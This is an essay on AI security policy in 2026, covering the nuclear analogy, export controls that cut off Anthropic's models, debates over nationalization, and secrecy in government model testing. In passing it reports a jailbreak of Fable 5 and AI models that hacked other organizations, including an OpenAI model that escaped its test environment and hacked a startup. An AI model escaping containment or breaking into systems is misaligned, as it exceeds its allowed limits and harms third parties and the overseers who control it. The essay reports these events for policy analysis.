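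Sears's cases have the same difficulty, because rivalry between states may cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate. In 1946, Soviet conduct in Iran and Turkey gave Americans reasons to distrust Stalin, whatever anyone told them about the bomb. Sears partly allows for this by including the distribution of power and leaders' beliefs among his variables, along with persuaders' efforts. But including these other factors makes it harder to tell how much the framing adds. A good test would compare two equally hostile pairs of states, where each pair talked about a danger in a different way.

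Another reader objected to Futerman's claim that the national framing is "definitionally" dangerous, arguing that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes an inadequate response to the danger, so it is trivially true that such failures leave people in danger. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition was slippery, and said he could imagine governments acting effectively even though macrosecuritization had failed. Whether the national framing causes the inadequate response is still open to dispute, and can be settled only by studying the cases.

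There are few examples. Futerman lists ten from Sears, but four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten cover only six subjects. Several involve the same two superpowers in the same decades. The AI case isn't over, so unlike the Baruch Plan, it can't yet count as a failure.

The view of AI as a technology for national supremacy predates Aschenbrenner, though he may have strengthened it. Sears began his AI case in 2014 and finished his dissertation a year before *Situational Awareness* appeared. Futerman draws on that dissertation when he says that AI already had this history, which might make the national framing easier to promote.

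### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Officials now compare AI with the atomic bomb as readily as scholars do. In 2024 a US government commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such comparisons are misdirecting policy.

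An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the weapons could kill multitudes within half an hour. If the head of an AI company decides to release a model, the harm comes later, when other people use it to attack infrastructure or develop a biological weapon, for example. Gibbons finds the comparison useful mainly as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person. But the difference matters a great deal for the argument about theft. Governments never offered the bomb to the public, so keeping it from enemies was most of the problem. AI companies sell access to their models, and protecting the weights from theft does not stop customers from misusing the models.

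Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences between AI and nuclear weapons, several of which make agreement on AI harder. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology already has great commercial value. Its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it has enough to strike back after an attack, but nobody can see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

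Some differences between the 1940s and today favor agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than they had in the 1940s, and that their interests clashed less. Futerman adds that nobody yet has superintelligence, whereas in 1946 one side already had the bomb and the other refused to renounce it until the two were equal. The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore weak evidence about the prospects for an AI treaty.

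Safety advocates have also compared AI to nuclear weapons. In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove the nuclear arms race. If that is right, people who meant to protect humanity may have made it easier for others to call for a new Manhattan Project.

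### Whether the two framings can coexist

Many leaders see a threat to the nation and a threat to humanity at the same time. In January 1946, Groves told Congress that the choice was between an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and "exclusive supremacy" for the United States and its dependable allies. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, came to support international control after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. Zaidi and Dafoe think the support of people like Byrnes, who put national interest first, can be crucial but disappears quickly when circumstances change.

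Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, goes further, arguing that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states present them as serving their own national security. That case should be easy to make for preventing nuclear war, which would destroy nations along with everyone else. Lewis-Jones thinks nuclear states resist this argument partly because the weapons have become part of their national identity.

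Appealing to humanity also has dangers. Hobson and Corry (2023), replying to Sears's earlier work in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy justified this way would safeguard humanity or globalize power. The worry is plausible, since Oppenheimer's committee wanted one body to own every uranium mine in the world. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would prefer to handle AI through risk management and ordinary policymaking, which require neither a national nor a global emergency. Futerman points out that much existing safety work, such as technical standards and testing, already takes this approach.

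The best evidence that the framings can coexist comes from arms control. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements in Moscow that limited their strategic weapons, though each still regarded the other as its main enemy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, issued as the country prepared for the next round of talks, treated the plan's failure in 1946 as a lesson for the negotiators. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the U.S.-Soviet talks as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. It concedes that the talks did little to reduce the arsenals but says they prepared the way for later treaties that did.

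The two sides were about as hostile as in 1946, but the terms were different. Each could keep its ability to retaliate and check on the other by satellite, without letting inspectors in. A national framing evidently doesn't rule out every agreement, though it may well rule out one that, like Baruch's, leaves a state exposed while its rival decides. An agreement on AI would need limits that each government could verify without seeing the other's model weights, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to monitor than nuclear tests and missiles.

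## How security demands can lead to state control of AI companies

Unlike the first atomic bombs, the most advanced AI belongs to private companies, so a government that wants control of it has to take control from them. Critics of the security framing expect the companies' need for protection to give officials a chance to do so.

### From help to control

The critics expect state control to grow roughly as follows. A company finds that it can't keep a determined state out of its systems, which RAND's doubts about the top security level suggest is true. It asks the government for intelligence about attackers, help with vetting staff, or a protected site. Officials agree, but they ask to see new models before release so that they know what they are protecting. Once they have seen a model, they form opinions about who should have it. By then the company relies on them too heavily to refuse,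 so the government gains a say over its releases and customers. Finally, the government would take ownership of the company.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a similar progression. Companies start by reporting their test results, security measures and large computing clusters. Officials then gain a say in risky releases, who may use a model and whether its weights may leave the company. Later, the government moves some of the work into classified programs and secure facilities, and claims priority on the company's computing power. Washington would seriously consider seizing a company only if all this failed or after a crisis. The article calls the earlier stages "soft nationalization" and describes them as well under way. The term is broad, since a company that has to report its test results still chooses its products and keeps its profits.

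The sequence can also stop partway. American arms makers have worked under security clearances and government inspection for decades, and their shareholders still own them. The Cairo Review predicts that AI companies will end up in a similar position, because a government takeover would raise hard questions about pay, liability, intellectual property and the Constitution.

The sequence does not have to begin with espionage. The article lists four events that could push Washington further toward state control: a model with alarming abilities, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Stolen weights could contribute to the geopolitical shock, but the other three events could happen without any theft.

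### What the law allows

The American government has used export control more forcefully than any other tool. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving such technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Commerce can also privately impose a license requirement on a single company, effective immediately, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, usually with particular buyers in mind.

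What these powers cover is less clear when the product is an AI model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous information the model produces, and on access to the running model. The weights fit the law best because a company could ship them. But people who use a model online never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign employees. It would also do little to prevent theft, because spies would take the weights without seeking a license.

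Remote access is the hardest to fit into export law. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked the power to regulate it.

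Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether officials could fill the gap by arguing that selling access to a model that customers can distill amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this unconvincing because sharing a compiled program with a foreigner is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The other main tool, the Defense Production Act of 1950, lets a president require companies to fill government orders before others and lets the government collect information about an industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to make developers report safety-test results and large computing clusters. Priority orders could take up much of a company's capacity without changing who owns the company.

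### The export controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model to 12 American companies so they could fix their own software, then added about 40 more in consultation with security agencies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 more organizations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. It also reports that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China.

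A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the longer list damaged trust, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite, and the National Security Agency began pressing for emergency export controls. The critics' sequence played out in a few weeks, as Anthropic consulted officials about its customers and the officials came to expect a veto. However, the two sides came together because of the danger that Mythos posed to other people's computers, not because Anthropic needed to protect its weights.

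On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of the model with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved the release, a person close to the company told Reuters. Then researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting the model past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because he feared cyberattacks on banks. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models.

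The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. A source familiar with the company said Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond and no earlier warning.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so by ten that evening it had shut off both models for everyone. The United States had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

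The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks compared it to making a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

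Lawyers disagreed about the order too. Rozenshtein thought it had a plausible legal basis, though he doubted it could cover all remote use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it stood on "very shaky legal ground". Members of Congress asked for the order's factual basis in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

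On June 26 Lutnick let a group of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and he allowed their foreign employees and Anthropic's to use it too. He kept the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected American organizations.

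By then, Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train a new classifier to screen requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. According to Lutnick's letter, as reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company also promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

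### Whether the government feared theft

Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter was mainly about the wrong people using a model that was good at hacking. A foreign intelligence officer could do that with a customer account and a working jailbreak, without copying the weights.

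The terms for lifting the controls suggest that officials were not mainly worried about theft. If they had been, they would probably have insisted on better-guarded servers. A promise to address "security risks" might cover that, but the main thing Anthropic changed before Fable 5 returned was the filter on customers' requests, which doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights.

The administration's record supports the same conclusion. In its last weeks, the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the most advanced models' weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Warnings about weight theft were already common. The Trump administration thus gave up the control that dealt most directly with weights, and a year later it acted against a model that alarmed it for other reasons.

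There is some evidence that the White House feared espionage. One unnamed source in Albergotti (2026), *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, said it acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear how the White House had learned of the suspected access, and Anthropic said that officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. The Cairo Review thinks classified information of this kind may exist but doubts that it was the main reason for the controls. The suspicion concerned use of the model, though a group with access could also have tried to distill it.

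Politics may also have played a part. Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. Commerce left other companies' models alone because, an official said, none exceeded the level of ability that Mythos had reached. That explanation doesn't rule out hostility toward Anthropic as a motive.

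The model's hacking abilities and the jailbreak were probably enough to make officials intervene. The talk of foreign intelligence does more to explain why the order barred only foreigners, even though a jailbreak is as useful to an American criminal as to a Chinese officer. Officials may have seen the danger as foreign, or they may have had no law for recalling dangerous software and so used one that distinguishes people by nationality. The second explanation is more plausible given Just Security's point that, without broader AI safety rules, Commerce may have had only private letters to use.

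Some critics blamed Anthropic's own warnings. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). If Girnus is right, safety advocates can invite state control by talking about dangerous capabilities, even if they never mention China. Amodei had asked for some state control days before Lutnick's letter arrived. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, but he also wanted protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions, which the letter did not include.

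### What stays after a reversal

In 2025, Leicht warned that predictions of a security takeover could be self-fulfilling. Leicht now expects a takeover, arguing in the August 2026 essay *Locked Down* that governments will not leave such dangerous technology in private hands and have good reasons not to. Leicht expects officials to ask whether someone could jailbreak a model, distill it or steal it from a poorly guarded data center. Companies can reply only that an attack is unlikely or would take time, which won't satisfy an intelligence agency.

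Restrictions then accumulate. An official panics and overreaches, the industry protests, and the government retreats partway. Some government control remains each time, perhaps a promise to consult or a power held in reserve, and the next official starts from there. Eventually, cloud companies must ask permission to host a model, developers to release one, and multinationals to send weights abroad. Leicht thinks most of the officials involved will act reluctantly, each in response to a separate danger.

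He also gives two reasons why resistance may be weak. In the 1990s the American government failed to stop the spread of encryption software, which anyone could copy and run. But advanced AI needs enormous data centers and scarce chips, so a government can find it and cut off its supplies. Also, Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, has always taken security seriously and is frightened of what it is building.

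In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He was describing what might happen to companies that ignored the president's June executive order, which invites them to show the government new models before release. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic, and said they didn't need to.

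Other companies adjusted before receiving a letter themselves. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". The system is formally voluntary, but companies face more pressure to comply after seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight.

Still, Leicht's theory is hard to refute if any leftover from a withdrawn restriction counts as evidence for it. A better test is whether governments ever give up a power over AI altogether, and the Trump administration did so twice in 2025. It revoked Biden's executive order, including the reporting duties based on the Defense Production Act, and it abandoned the export rule on weights. In both cases, a new administration was undoing its predecessor's work before any model had frightened it. The ratchet Leicht describes may therefore continue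 only if new models keep frightening the government, and an election can reverse it.

### Whether a single project would be more secure

If fear of theft is a reason for state control, it matters whether state control would prevent theft. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider an extreme case in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note. They compare a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, with several competing projects.

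Merging AI companies into one national project would leave fewer security systems for spies to break into. The project would have more money for defense than any one company, and probably the best protection the government can provide. But it would also be a more valuable target, so rival states might attack it harder, and perhaps earlier, before its defenses were ready. It might not even have fewer weak points, because some of these multiply with the number of people and buildings, and a vast national project could have more of both than several companies put together.

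The government could also improve security without merging the companies. It could protect several of them at once, or it could set strict standards and leave the companies to meet them. They would have a strong commercial reason to meet those standards.

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's weights would be harder to steal but thieves would try harder, and they don't know which effect would be larger. They expect a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has the resources for a major attack and would have more reason to launch one. This weakens Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, which depends on the project being able to keep China out.

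They tentatively judge that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. When several companies compete, each has experts who could recognize wrongdoing at another company and a motive to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, so outsiders can use them. A single project would face less risk of exposure and less pressure to sell, and it would work more closely with the president. Its leaders could keep the most capable systems for themselves or secretly train those systems to be loyal to the leaders. At worst, a small group could use the systems to take power permanently.

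Congress could reduce these dangers, for instance by requiring the project to let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last, because a project with enormous power could ignore them, whereas it couldn't ignore a competitor.

The danger added by a merger depends on how many independent companies there would be without it. If two or three firms dominated the industry and all worked closely with the White House, power would already be concentrated. The objection also applies less to measures like the June controls, which left the companies competing with one another. But if one official decides which companies may sell their models, having several companies protects less against concentrated power than it appears to.

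### Signs that nationalization is not coming

In July 2026, an OpenAI model created an opening for nationalization when it escaped its test environment and hacked a technology startup. A Democrat and a Republican in the House responded with an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill was another push for state control that was not prompted by theft.

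The White House chose something much milder. On September 29 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out its terms. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that these controls work, and an independent board committee should make sure the company fixes any problems.

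The accord creates no legal duties. It allows that laws might eventually make sense, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. This is strong evidence against a steady move toward nationalization. Trump left oversight to auditors and company boards within four months of cutting off Anthropic's models, and after the July hack. The June executive order also did not require licenses for frontier models.

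The accord is weaker evidence about informal control. The companies signed it knowing what had happened to Anthropic, and Commerce kept all the powers it had claimed in June. A government that can stop a release with a letter may see little need to own AI companies or even to pass new laws.

Officials who discussed ownership in 2026 mostly talked about money. Senior members of the administration held early talks with AI companies about taking shares in them or sharing their profits, according to reports cited in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration already had a stake in the chipmaker Intel. From the left, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company. Owning shares can give the government influence over a company, but none of these proposals depended on the claim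 that Chinese spies were about to steal the companies' models.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn came closer to what critics fear, mentioning "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as early contingency planning rather than a policy about to take effect.

### The arguments over public ownership

Some people want nationalization for reasons that have little to do with China. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a left-wing case for it in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026). He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs and says that people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on taking it away from them. He points to a bill Anthropic supports, which he says would have regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people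 or cause $1 billion in damage. He also finds it damning that people continue work they think might end in human extinction.

Some readers thought Ackerman was proposing a bailout, and one told him about the huge sums France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies. The Act would be poorly suited to that, because it lets a president direct what companies produce, not confiscate them. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

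Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders would wait for AI companies to fail before nationalizing them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that the business may never be profitable because frontier models are expensive, lose their value within months and compete with free models. If the business collapses, they want the government to run the research side like a national laboratory and the data centers like a water or power utility. They would make the most important models "open" and "transparent", which is almost the opposite of the secret project that critics of the security framing fear.

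Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street article, opposes public ownership on any grounds. He argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches or products will succeed, and that competing firms find out by trying many. If the government owned the companies, he says, officials would choose instead, and they would choose for political reasons. He thinks the history of communications technology shows that state control endangers innovation and free speech. He considers equity stakes and profit-sharing deals milder versions of the same mistake.

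Theft is a hard case for Thierer because markets give companies too little reason to prevent it. A company whose model is stolen loses some business, but if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, other people suffer most of the harm. Thierer does accept regulations that apply to everyone, and a law that set the same security standard for all frontier developers would address theft without the ownership he objects to. He published his article on June 8, four days before Lutnick sent his private letter to one company.

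## Secrecy, classification and the vetting of researchers

When a government controls an AI company by private letter, the public may never learn what the company agreed to. Critics of the security framing also expect secrecy to spread inside AI companies as the companies hide their research from spies. Both kinds of secrecy could make AI less safe, because outsiders sometimes notice flaws that a developer missed, as Amazon's researchers did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

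### What a lab can share without helping a thief

A lab can limit who knows its research secrets with a need-to-know rule, which lets employees learn about a project only if their work requires it. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had applied such a rule to its o1 model, which staff could discuss in shared offices only with colleagues on the project.

Restricting who can see a lab's training data and methods makes leaks less likely, but it can hinder safety work. Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The cause may lie in the training data or in how the lab rewarded the model's answers, and a researcher who can't see either has to guess from the finished model. People outside the company are worse off. If a lab finds a way to detect deception in its models but doesn't publish it because the paper would reveal how the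 lab trains them, other labs can't check the method or use it.

Government classification shrinks the group further. In the United States, only citizens can normally get a security clearance, and the process often takes months. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects the views of researchers who mostly favor a larger national security role in AI. Even these researchers warn that hiring and clearances move too slowly for a crisis, and they want a reserve of experts who already hold clearances.

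Much of what the public needs to know about AI risks would not help anyone steal a model's weights. A thief needs passwords, network plans or a willing insider, and a report that a model can help design a virus or that it broke out of a test provides none of these. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked into other organizations. Neither company had to reveal how it guarded its weights to confirm this.

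Some information helps both safety researchers and attackers. A working jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards are weak, and it also lets anyone get past them. A detailed account of a training method may explain a model's dangerous habits while helping a rival build a better model. A developer who knows the questions on a test can train a model to do well on it. In these cases, a lab or government can often publish the finding and withhold the jailbreak, the training details or the test questions. Rivals can learn even from a test score alone how far ahead the leader is, which may affect how hard they race, but protecting weights from theft doesn't require hiding the score.

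### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on new models gave officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary program.

The test measures how good a model is at hacking. The order assigns development of this "classified benchmarking process" to the Treasury Department, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model has reached the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the order doesn't require them to publish anything.

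Under the voluntary program, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or other permission to develop or release a model.

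The order opens with a policy of protecting American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". But its test for which models the government wanted to see is how well they can hack other people's computers, and the section on new models sets no standard for guarding weights. In a separate memorandum signed three days later, the president told defense and intelligence officials to help companies secure their data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

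There is a good reason to classify the test itself. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that a public benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and can't detect. This is a concern about spies, but the secret belongs to the government, not an AI company. The concern also doesn't justify withholding a short summary of each result. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. By contrast, regulators of drugs and cars work from published criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can eventually review.

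Other critics focused on the NSA's power. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, which generally opposes heavy regulation, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but "can't decline the label" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It suggests using federally funded research centers as assessors because they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI companies. That would allow a second opinion without making the test public.

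Supporters saw the order as a modest start. Brianna Rosen, one of the researchers who welcomed it, thought classified tests and closer work with industry would make the government's handling of AI more systematic. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, but Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. In this case, the rivalry with China led to less government review. The final order allowed 30 days, which pleased David Sacks, the White House adviser, who said labs could take part without delaying their releases.

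Some supporters also thought the secrecy might weaken the tests. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen's, saw no role for independent evaluators in the order and doubted that government staff alone could keep up with new models. Joe O'Brien worried that the NSA would miss models that companies use only internally, which are often their most capable.

The Congressional Research Service also points out that if companies send the government sensitive details about their models, federal computers become a target for the spies that secrecy is meant to stop. Each additional agency with access also has staff who could leak those details, so greater secrecy doesn't necessarily improve security if the information is held in more places.

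The clause against licensing covers only the order's section on new models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off Anthropic's models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement that followed a "de facto" licensing system.

### What the government has published

Officials finished the voluntary program's rules, known as the framework, in early August and decided not to publish them. Only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The executive order did not require this secrecy, because it classified the test of hacking ability but not the rules.

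Chris McGuire, a national security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies technology competition with China, called the decision "baffling" and said the country can't regulate such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules. His objection shows that concern about China doesn't have to lead to secrecy.

The decision also gave some companies an advantage. *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, from the AI Now Institute, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. The government largely left out open-source developers, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, when a coalition of left- and right-wing groups demanded publication. A small developer can't prepare for a test whose rules only its larger competitors have read. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted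 access to all AI models but wouldn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, but they disclosed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents despite its agreement with the group.

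In June 2026 the administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small civilian office in the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. In April the White House had removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in May the department had deleted a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the director's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic.

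Preventing weight theft is a poor explanation for CAISI's halt in publishing. Its publications had included security flaws it found in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a letter asking for publication to resume, Republican Senator Ted Budd said this work helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained in August that CAISI was also withholding findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. Neither kind of finding would help anyone steal an American model, and a politician who mainly wanted to beat China would have reason to publish both.

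Rivalry between agencies is another possible explanation. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing, also gained influence from the executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Some officials thought the order gave CAISI's work to others. By November CAISI had a new name but still no permanent director, and the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes fears that political officials might soften the center's findings to please the industry.

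The earlier system wasn't fully open either, since CAISI's original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't require the results to be public. But at least some of its reports were public in 2025, and by late 2026 there were no new public reports.

### When withholding the method makes sense

The strongest recent case for secrecy came from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks that its Mythos Preview model had helped find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most common cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected systems in use.

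In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that they had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and did not reveal the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

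This secrecy has a clear defense. Replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government computers takes time, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish replacing their own until the first half of 2027. A published method would help attackers immediately, before defenders had finished that work. People can also act on the warning without knowing the method, because the advice to change standards doesn't depend on it. Anthropic published its attacks in July, when no working system was at risk, so its decision in December looks like a response to the danger rather than a habit of secrecy.

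The partial disclosure still caused trouble. On December 2, the NSA called for urgent upgrades, but on the same day it and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), even security experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, a critique by the privacy and security specialist Soghoian (2026), describes academic cryptographers as largely silent. As Soghoian understood it, those who knew the details had promised secrecy and would risk losing access to the biggest event in their field if they spoke.

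Secrecy also makes the claims hard to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that some attacks are easy to verify, because the discoverer can share the code and others can watch it recover secret keys. For subtler attacks, a computer-checked proof helps, but experts must still confirm that the proof addresses the right question. Only people admitted by the companies or the government could check the December findings in either way. That is a good reason to admit independent cryptographers, but not to publish the attack.

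*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that before the statement, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

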